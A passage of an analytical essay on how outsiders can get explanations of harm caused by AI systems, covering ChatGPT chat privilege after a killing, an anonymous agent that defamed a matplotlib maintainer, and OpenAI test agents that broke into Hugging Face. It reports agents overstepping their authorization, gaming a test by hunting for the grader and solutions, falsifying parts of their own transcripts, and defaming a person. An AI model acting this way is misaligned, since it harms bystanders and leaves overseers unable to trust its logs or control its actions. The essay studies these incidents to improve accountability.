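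OpenAI's refusal to give Adams's estate the chats may be consistent with this. The estate asked before it sued, and a company that gave a dead man's chats to anyone who asked would be careless with all its users' privacy. The refusal is much harder to defend once a court can set conditions on their disclosure.

OpenAI could explain some things without disclosing Soelberg's messages, such as what it told ChatGPT to do about false beliefs and how long it tested the model. A company might call documents with this information trade secrets, but it cannot use the user's privacy as a reason to withhold them.

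The chats may also be less private than users suppose. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review conversations without users' consent. Even if this is true, users could reasonably object to both a company's reviewers and a stranger's lawyers reading their chats.

### What therapists and lawyers have to reveal

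In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the person or calling the police. The court accepted that this duty could override confidentiality: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat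 against a reasonably identifiable victim.

*Tarasoff* concerns warnings given before the harm, so it fits Doe's case better than Adams's. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot with 700 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gave in August 2025. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and an automated scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 630 people planning attacks and 70,000 who aren't, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but only by reading the chats. This is a serious objection to a broad duty to warn, but not to explaining a death afterwards, which requires no prediction.

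A later California case applied the *Tarasoff* rule to records. In *Mavroudis v. Superior Court* (1980), parents whose son had attacked them sued over the failure to warn them and asked for his psychiatric records. The appeal court told the trial judge to read the records privately first, to see whether they showed that his therapists had recognised, or should have recognised, a danger to identifiable people. Adams's estate needs to know nearly the same thing about OpenAI.

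Lawyers work under a different exception, which removes protection from conversations in which the client was seeking help to commit a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer suspected nothing. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a user who asked how to poison a relative would lose protection. Judging by the public chats, Soelberg probably would not, because asking whether a printer was spying on him was not asking for help with a crime.

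Both exceptions are meant for cases in which the client is dangerous and the professional has done nothing wrong. Adams's estate, however, alleges that the chatbot made its user more dangerous. A privilege for AI conversations would therefore need another exception, for cases with good evidence that the system's replies contributed to serious harm to someone other than the user.

The doctors and lawyers in Altman's comparison can lose their licences, and their patients and clients can sue them for malpractice. OpenAI argues in Florida that it had no duty to warn. A company may ask for a new law while defending itself under the present one, but outsiders would be worse off if lawmakers gave AI companies a therapist's privilege without the duties that come with it.

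### Millions of chats in a copyright case

In a copyright case, courts have already ordered OpenAI to hand over far more conversations than Adams's estate wants. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for using their work and want to see how often ChatGPT reproduces it.

*The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes a May 2025 order by Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that required OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs, even those that users had deleted. The order, issued in an unrelated copyright case, exempted some business customers. It remained in force until September 2025, so it covered the last months of Soelberg's life. If he deleted chats in that period, they probably still exist.

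Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal, according to *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* (Schliep, 2026). OpenAI had objected that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

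The orders came with protections. The sample left out temporary and deleted chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes, and OpenAI had to remove identifying details. The people who receive the chats may not pass them on without permission or use them commercially, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Above the Law's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls this frightening and questions whether anonymisation can keep the chats private. The doubt is reasonable, because someone who describes their job, their town and their divorce is easy to identify without a name.

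Anonymising the chats in the Adams case would be pointless, since the user's identity is already public. Disclosure there would reveal far more about one man, but it would not affect millions of strangers. A court that orders the disclosure of 20 million conversations to count copied newspaper articles would struggle to justify keeping one conversation private after a killing.

### Opening part of a conversation

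A judge could read the log first, as in *Mavroudis*, much as a European court now reads a credit agency's trade secrets before deciding what the customer may see. This limits how many people read it. But the log may run to thousands of pages, and a judge has little time and no training in psychiatry or language models. If a privilege modelled on attorney-client privilege covered the log, the judge might not be allowed to read it, because California judges generally may not read messages between lawyer and client to decide whether they are privileged.

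Redaction lets the family's lawyers see the relevant parts with the rest blacked out, which works well for hiding medical history unrelated to the case. But a redactor who finds the relevant parts by searching for the victim's name could black out messages that matter. The estate alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he could trust no one except ChatGPT itself, and a message like that might never mention his mother. ChatGPT's replies also make little sense without the messages they answer, so the redactor would have to leave in much of what Soelberg wrote.

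A neutral examiner appointed by the court could read everything and answer set questions. How often did Soelberg accuse his mother of something, and how often did ChatGPT agree, disagree or change the subject? Did it ever suggest seeing a doctor? Did any safeguard alert OpenAI's staff? The examiner could quote the important exchanges and leave out the rest. An examiner would cost more than the other two options, and the family would have to trust someone else's choice of questions, so they should be able to add their own.

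An examiner seems the best choice where the user is alive and has kept the chats private. In the Adams case, there is a good argument for giving the lawyers on both sides the full history under a protective order, because Soelberg made so much of it public and his own estate is suing over it.

That order should allow disclosure beyond the lawyers, who could otherwise learn what happened and be unable to tell the family. Erik Soelberg is Adams's grandson and the son of the man who killed her. In a statement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son* (2025), he said that ChatGPT had "pushed forward my father's darkest delusions". He has reason to care about his father's privacy as well as his grandmother's death, and a judge could let him read the conversations on the same terms as the lawyers.

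## An agent that attacked a volunteer's reputation: explanation when the owner is unknown

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh's character. The agent's owner was anonymous, so Shambaugh did not know whom to ask for an explanation, whereas Adams's estate knows which company holds the chats it wants to read.

### A rejected submission

Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review the changes that other programmers propose, and people using AI tools had been sending them a lot of poor ones. Matplotlib therefore accepted new code only if a human was involved and could show that they understood it.

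On 10 February Shambaugh closed a submission from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. The agent had taken on a small task that Shambaugh had set aside for beginners to learn from. He had spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent doing it himself.

The next day the agent posted an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion of the code. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how the agent searched for personal information about him, presented made-up details as fact, and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. He published his own account on 12 February and asked the agent's owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, records that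 the agent posted an apology. However, it left the article up and kept submitting code to other projects.

Six days after the article appeared, the owner came forward anonymously. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, and they usually answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the article or read it before it was published. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." They did not explain why they had let the agent keep running during those six days. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the deployer as unknown.

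Shambaugh was a bystander, since the agent made no decision about him, but unlike the neighbour without water, he was also its target. He knew from the start that an AI had acted, but not for whom. The owner later explained some of the reasons and partly apologised, but nobody could question the owner or impose any consequences.

A second mistake in the same week shows how much it matters to know who is responsible. The technology magazine Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. Readers knew who had published the quotes, and within days the magazine retracted the article and the reporter apologised and took responsibility.

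### What the public traces could show

GitHub, the website where programmers had been discussing the code, displays the time of each public action. Using a method that a reader sent him, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. No single person could have kept that up, so software was almost certainly doing the work. But the agent published the article 8 hours in, and its owner could have sent it an order in the seventh hour without GitHub showing it. *No One to Blame* (2026), which uses the incident to test a framework for AI that nobody can be held accountable for, likewise marks conditions missing from public sources as "not detected", because they may still be present in a real deployment.

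The style and speed of the writing also suggest that an AI wrote the article. The agent's posts are full of bold type, lists and short leading questions, and it published two researched pieces of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have written them. The owner's statement wanders, has spelling mistakes and uses the curly apostrophes that a word processor produces, while the agent's apostrophes are straight. This is good evidence of who composed the article, but little evidence of who wanted it.

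The most revealing document is SOUL.md, the file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. The version the owner released calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. It contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate trickery people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent had posted its own copy on its blog, which matched except for a few missing lines at the end. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the owner could post to the same blog and may have supplied both copies.

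The agent's own statements are no more reliable. In a later comment, it wrote that its owner had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice.

Shambaugh weighed the evidence and gave odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Evidence for it | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without orders or approval | 75% | The 59-hour block, the agent's apology, and no attacks on anybody else | The agent's full log, including every message from the owner |
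| The owner ordered or approved the article | 20% | The owner is anonymous, waited six days, and could have sent messages throughout | The same messages |
| A person wrote it or prompted it by hand while posing as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents | The log, or a model company's record of automated requests |

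These estimates are Shambaugh's, and he was the target, though he also set out the evidence against the explanation he favours. The 75% may be a little high. The 59 hours, the speed and the style strongly suggest that an AI wrote the article rather than a human impostor, but they are hardly any evidence that the owner didn't tell it to. Willison makes a similar point, that it is trivial to prompt an agent into doing this kind of thing. To rule out an order, Shambaugh has to rely mostly on the owner's word and on behaviour that doesn't fit a malicious owner, such as the apology.

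The 75% also covers two possibilities. The owner may have written a combative file and paid no attention to the result, or the agent may have made the file more combative, since OpenClaw lets agents edit it. A dated history of the file would show which happened. Shambaugh had asked for one, but the owner said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario matters little, because personal attacks are now easy to make and hard to trace either way. This is true for people who weren't attacked, but someone who was will usually want to know whether the cause was malice or carelessness, and a court might ask the same question.

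The missing records probably existed. OpenClaw stores its data on the user's own machine, with no central server, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The owner therefore had the best copy and was free to edit or delete it. The owner also said they had switched between models from several providers, so that no company saw everything the agent was doing. But the company whose model wrote the article may still have received the personality file, and any order to attack, in a single request. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the software normally sends it the instructions and the recent conversation each time. Shambaugh had no way to tell which company's model wrote the article.

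### Claims against a hidden principal

Agency law has long dealt with people who act for somebody they do not name. If a landlord's caretaker books a plumber and lets him believe that the caretaker is the customer, the landlord is an *undisclosed principal*. If nobody pays, the plumber can sue the caretaker because, as Riedl and Desai explain, the plumber was relying on the only person he knew about. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, the plumber can usually claim against the landlord too once he finds out who the landlord is, provided the caretaker had authority to make the booking. If the caretaker says that he is acting for someone but not for whom, he is normally still bound by the contract. If he names the landlord and had authority, the plumber's contract is with the landlord alone.

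These rules protect the plumber because a caretaker who does not want to pay for someone else's pipes will name the landlord. That works only if the agent can be sued and has something to lose. A company such as Workday meets both conditions, but software meets neither. Riedl and Desai suggest training AI agents to disclose their principals as part of being honest, and think courts might one day hold developers liable if their agents hide whom they work for.

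Shambaugh had no contract with anyone, so he would have to sue in tort, probably for defamation. A human ghostwriter who writes a defamatory article is liable for it, and often so is whoever hired them. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so MJ Rathbun's owner could not blame the agent as though it were a disobedient employee. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the owner was at fault, and the instruction "You respond, dont ask me" would be useful evidence of carelessness.

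None of this helps until somebody finds the owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that nobody can begin to assess negligence before tying the AI's act to the human who sent it. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines, including agency law, negligence and strict liability, and finds that all five fail when nobody can identify a developer or deployer. Shambaugh's case is slightly better because the makers of OpenClaw are known, but they gave away general-purpose software and had no part in running this agent.

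### Asking a court for the name

An American in Shambaugh's position can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to let him demand account details from GitHub. Federal law mostly protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it does not excuse them from handing over records. The larger obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech. Many state courts therefore examine the claim before they expose the speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court set out an influential test:

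1. The plaintiff tries to notify the anonymous speaker, who can then oppose the request.
2. The plaintiff identifies the exact statements that are supposed to be unlawful.
3. The plaintiff produces enough evidence to support each part of the claim.
4. The court weighs the strength of the case, and the need for the name, against the speaker's right to remain anonymous.

Some courts leave out the final weighing, but a plaintiff can still lose there. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware wanted to unmask someone who had called him paranoid on a local website. The state's supreme court refused, because readers would take the remark as opinion, and opinions are not defamatory. Much of MJ Rathbun's article is similar. "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is a guess about Shambaugh's motives that nobody could prove false. Shambaugh would have a better chance with the article's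 made-up details, if they were presented as fact and were damaging enough.

The owner's story might weaken their claim to anonymity. If they did not write, order or read the article, it is hard to argue that identifying them would expose a speaker. If they claim the article as their speech, they have to take responsibility for its contents. Courts have not settled how the protection for anonymous speech applies to text that no person wrote, and a judge might protect the owner anyway, to avoid discouraging other people from speaking anonymously.

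English courts can order someone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), the House of Lords ordered the customs authority to name the importers of a patented chemical. Applicants need a good arguable case, and the order must be proportionate.

A court order can reveal only what the company knows. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and virtual machine, so GitHub may have had little more than an e-mail address created for the agent and the network address it connected from. Shambaugh might then need further orders against the e-mail company and an internet provider, and either could have deleted its logs by then. In many American states he would have only a year to bring a defamation claim.

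The volunteer might not have wanted the owner's name. He had offered the owner anonymity, and when he later found clues to their location, he kept them to himself because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. He wanted to know which model the agent had used and what was in its instructions. A court would give him the name first, and let him demand records showing this only if his lawsuit went ahead.

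### A number plate for agents

Several researchers would rather build the link between agent and owner in advance. The proposals vary, but an identifier could work roughly like a car's number plate:

1. The owner proves their identity to a registrar, which issues an identifier and a secret digital key.
2. The agent uses the key to sign each post or submission, so that nobody without the key can copy its identifier.
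3. The website checks the signature and displays the identifier.
4. Anyone the agent harms gives the identifier to the registrar, which passes on a message to the owner or, if a court orders it, reveals the name.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) explains why existing labels are not enough. The access codes that programs use usually identify a user on only one service, and any attacker can copy an agent's name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a scheme without a central registrar, in which an agent's profile can include its owner's identifier and a fingerprint of its model. But the identifier doesn't show who the owner is unless somebody has checked, and MJ Rathbun kept changing models, so its fingerprint would have kept changing too.

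*AICID* (2026) proposes giving AI scientists their own identifiers. A human operator would have to log in with an ORCID, the number that researchers attach to their papers. MJ Rathbun described itself as a scientific coder, so it resembles the agents the scheme is meant for. The scheme would make a careless operator easy to reach, but a dishonest one could still use a false name, because anyone with an e-mail address can open an ORCID account.

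*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Kevin Werbach's plan for a fuller registration, modelled on company registration, that would record what an agent is for, who is responsible for it and what data it may use. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach offers limited liability, which courts could set aside, as an incentive to register. Outsiders would find the owner more easily but might recover less money. Rajagopalan also wants owners to show they can pay for damage, and wants a way to suspend agents, as regulators already require for aircraft and lorries. The EU requires providers of the high-risk systems listed in the AI Act to register, but coding agents are not on that list.

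With an identifier, Shambaugh could have messaged the owner on the day the article appeared. The owner could then have taken it down, stopped the agent and saved the history of its instructions. Since the owner eventually answered a public appeal, they might well have answered a private message too. But an identifier would not have shown whether the owner had ordered the article, so a rule would also have to require owners to keep logs. An identifier would also have helped much less if the 20% explanation is true, because an owner who planned an attack would have been unlikely to register the agent first.

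### Privacy, anonymity and models at home

An identifier that follows an agent everywhere could reveal a great deal about the agent's owner. The same agent might order medicine, look for a new job and argue about politics, and anyone who matched its identifier across websites could link these activities. AI Frontiers recommends that identifiers collect little data, with clear rules on who may use it and for what. It also notes that people can copy, split and merge agents, so a registry would have to track their ancestry. Websites could reduce the privacy risk by each showing a different code for the same agent and leaving the registrar to connect the codes.

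Anonymous speech is harder to protect. GitHub's terms already make a human responsible for each automated account, but MJ Rathbun's owner could have signed up as an ordinary user. To catch unregistered agents, a website would have to ask its users to prove that they are human, and perhaps who they are. A whistleblower who has never used an AI agent would then lose some protection. It seems more sensible to ask for identifiers where agents change shared code, spend money or make bookings, but not for ordinary comments. This would have covered MJ Rathbun's submission to matplotlib, which could be traced to the same agent as the article.

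*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent's owner without registration. The victim can see what the agent did but not whose it is, while the model company can see the account but not what the agent did outside. The police or a website's abuse team would therefore put a random code where the agent will read it, note the time, and ask model companies to search their records from those few minutes for the code. MJ Rathbun regularly checked GitHub for mentions of itself, so a comment containing such a code might have been enough to trace its owner. Changing providers would have given the owner little protection, because a matching account at any one company would be enough.

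In tests by Chocron and colleagues, an exact search found every code they had planted in a conversation. Some agents summarise or rewrite a message before the model sees it, which can destroy the code, so the researchers also tried planting combinations of writing habits. With five habits planted and a match on at least three, they recognised 96.4% of the marked conversations but wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. Among 10,000 unrelated conversations, about 150 would match by mistake, so they want people to review each match before anyone acts on it.

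The method does not work if the owner runs the model on their own computer, because then no company has an account to find. Such an owner can also ignore a registration law, at least until a website requires an identifier. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to judge whether identity schemes for agents will work at scale, and lists tampering and circumvention among the problems.

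A website can still remove an article or close an account without knowing who owns it, which may be the quickest help an outsider can get. GitHub hosted MJ Rathbun's blog as well as its code, but Shambaugh asked the company not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what happened.

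## The Hugging Face intrusion: what logs could and could not show

Shambaugh could not find out whether MJ Rathbun's owner had ordered the article, because the owner had the agent's full log. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, which at first did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face was also a bystander, but in a much stronger position than a volunteer like Shambaugh. It had its own logs and engineers, it hired forensic specialists, and the agents' developer came forward within days.

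### A week without a name

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that the company's services use). When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

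Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them. It thought the model might be either a commercial one whose safety training somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that a person wanted to attack the company, which reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI did not know at first that its models were responsible either. According to its technical report of 26 August, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving in an internal test. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two.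 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

The match was strong evidence because each company had found the same credentials in its own investigation, and neither had written the other's records. But the companies could make the match only because OpenAI followed up an alert and contacted Hugging Face, which might otherwise have spent months looking for a criminal who didn't exist.

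### What each company's records showed

Hugging Face's logs were most useful for showing what the agents had accessed. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a much fuller account on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which says that the company recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Some of this evidence came from a machine outside both companies that the agents had worked from. Hugging Face copied some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. The agents may have taken other actions that the company could not recover.

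The company's description of the five datasets also seems to have changed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 29 July, quotes the report as saying they contained solutions to the test the agents were taking and to a similar one. In the version Schneier quoted five days later, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" with those tests. A log can show that someone opened a file, but deciding what the file was for requires judgement.

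OpenAI's logs showed which models were involved and what they had been asked to do. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own systems. OpenAI also reported more of the damage, including that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

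OpenAI's records also go back further than Hugging Face's, which begin on 9 July. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. On 27 June an alert led its staff to notice odd behaviour in an ExploitGym run, and they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. They made some repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

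If Hugging Face wants to know whether OpenAI was careless, these dates matter more than most of the 17,600 actions. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. A prosecutor would have to show what people at the company knew or intended, and an agent's log contains little about that. The alerts, the staff's messages about them and records of the decision to restart would be more useful. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

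### What the agents were after

Hugging Face inferred in its July report that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same motive. On the same day as OpenAI's report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had read the agents' transcripts with the help of AI, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was marked.

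Many agents had a task that was impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents soon found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated marker would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method. They therefore looked for information about the marker, which they hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never built such a check. According to METR, the agents could just have submitted their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to get past this nonexistent check.

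The two accounts of motive differ partly in emphasis. METR's investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the marker and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the marker for about 60% and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Hugging Face's inference was therefore reasonable, though it probably emphasized the lesser motive.

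Hugging Face's July summary describes a single agent, but from the transcripts METR counted roughly 700 that took part, out of about 1,200 that were exchanging messages. Many recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

Such statements may not reflect what drove the agents. Re-running the model can help test them, and Anthropic did this after its own models entered outside systems. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it made the agents' motives harder to check.

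### Six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI and demanded the transcripts in discovery. The public learned about them sooner because OpenAI gave investigators access. As Platformer points out, nobody required OpenAI to make this much detail public.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to stay for two days. They first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the gaps in this set, OpenAI gave them a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access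 to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment, but not how far the intrusion had reached, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Hugging Face would presumably have wanted the first two of these omitted topics included.

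OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a broad description of its scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version contained more than a hundred. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they mark, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls while drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but people who depend on invitations have a reason to be polite that an accident investigator with legal powers does not.

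According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that such an investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. In this case, METR's investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues could not read those transcripts themselves, since most were extremely long and many ran to millions of words. They gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to change Hugging Face's private code under a false label, but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if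 it had lied. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They do not know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, all stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

### A transcript that an agent can change

Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, in tests that the investigators easily spotted. The investigators looked for subtler changes and found none, but they would have missed a good enough forgery. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, but neither report explains the apparent conflict.

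The agents were apparently trying to fool an automated grader, not to mislead Hugging Face. Even so, Hugging Face cannot rely on a log of an agent's actions if the agent was able to edit it. Such a log is still useful where it matches records the agent could not change, such as the victim's own server records.

The usual protection has two parts. The system that keeps the log should run somewhere the agent cannot reach, and record what it sees for itself instead of what the agent reports. It should also make later changes visible. One common way is to give each entry a code calculated from its own text and from the code before it:

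*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. If someone alters entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The company that owns the log could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest code with someone else. These deposits would have helped the Tesla plaintiffs if somebody had edited a file, but not if somebody had deleted everything before making a deposit. The chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it, because it only detects later changes.

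### What a useful log contains

The log for the agent that cut off the neighbour's water can be much shorter than one for 700 agents attacking a company, but it should contain the same kinds of information.

| What to record | For the plumber's booking | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The landlord wrote, "Get the leak at number 12 fixed" | Whether the landlord asked for this |
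| Model version and settings | The exact model, the software firm's standing instructions and any safeguards in use | Whether anyone can repeat the run |
| Tool calls and their results | The agent searched the invoices, found "14" and sent it to the plumber | Where the mistake came in |
| Permissions | The agent could book repairs up to £500 without approval | Whether it broke its limits or they were too loose |
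| Time stamps | Search at 09:14:07, booking at 09:14:31 | Whether this booking caused the harm, and whether anyone had time to stop it |

Unlike Shambaugh, METR could establish what the agents had been told to do. OpenAI had instructed them to attack only the program assigned to them, so there is no sign that anyone ordered the attack on Hugging Face. The settings matter because a model's name can mislead. The GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use has safeguards that OpenAI had turned off or reduced for the test, so somebody who tried to reproduce the attack with it might fail.

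Time stamps let an outsider match the agent's log with their own. The transcripts OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated those times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. A neighbour with one dry tap could not do that, and would be better served by a booking number that appears in both the agent's log and the plumber's, much as the same credentials appeared in both companies' investigations.

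### Six months under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system in use. The Act specifies what to record only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record at least when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must decide whether "relevant" events include an agent's instructions, permissions and tool calls. Article 12 does not mention protecting the log from alteration.

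Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep any of these logs that are under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

Six months would have been long enough for Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion within days, but it is much too short for many other outsiders. The Tesla plaintiffs asked for the crash data four years after the crash. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a company could lawfully delete the log long before the deadline. A regulator could argue that a system capable of injuring bystanders needs a longer period to suit its purpose, but outsiders cannot rely on a regulator doing so.

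Outsiders also have no right under these articles to read the log. Article 21 requires a provider to give access to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request. An outsider who can't use a data-access request or a lawsuit can only complain to an authority and hope that it requests the log.

These rules would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even if the logging duties had already been in force. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include testing a model's hacking skills, and the Act mostly excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market. That exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one.

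### Storage is cheap and reading is expensive

Storing full logs would be a small burden for companies, but reviewing them can be expensive. If each of METR's 1,300 transcripts held 40 million characters, they would take up about 52 gigabytes in total, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The investigators spent $400,000 on computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, and still had to trust summaries they could not fully check. A landlord's AI agent would produce far less text, so a person could probably read the record of one errand in a few minutes.

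Victims may also have trouble getting AI to help them read the logs. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR's investigators ran into similar filters at OpenAI, but the company switched them off. An outsider without an invitation or spare computing power could have used neither workaround.

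Privacy is a stronger objection. A lettings agent's log would contain tenants' payslips, private e-mails and perhaps the landlord's bank details. Keeping all of it for years would expose many people for the sake of the few who are harmed, and would make the log worth stealing. The landlord could keep only a list of the agent's actions, but this would show the neighbour that the agent booked a plumber for number 14 without showing him the old invoice.

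It seems better to decide what to keep by what the agent did. When it sends a message, spends money, books someone or refuses an applicant, the landlord could keep the full log entry, and the material the agent relied on, until the deadline for a claim has passed. The landlord could delete the rest after six months unless somebody complains first. This would not preserve evidence of every harm, because an agent can hurt people by failing to act, and a repair it never arranged leaves no booking to keep.

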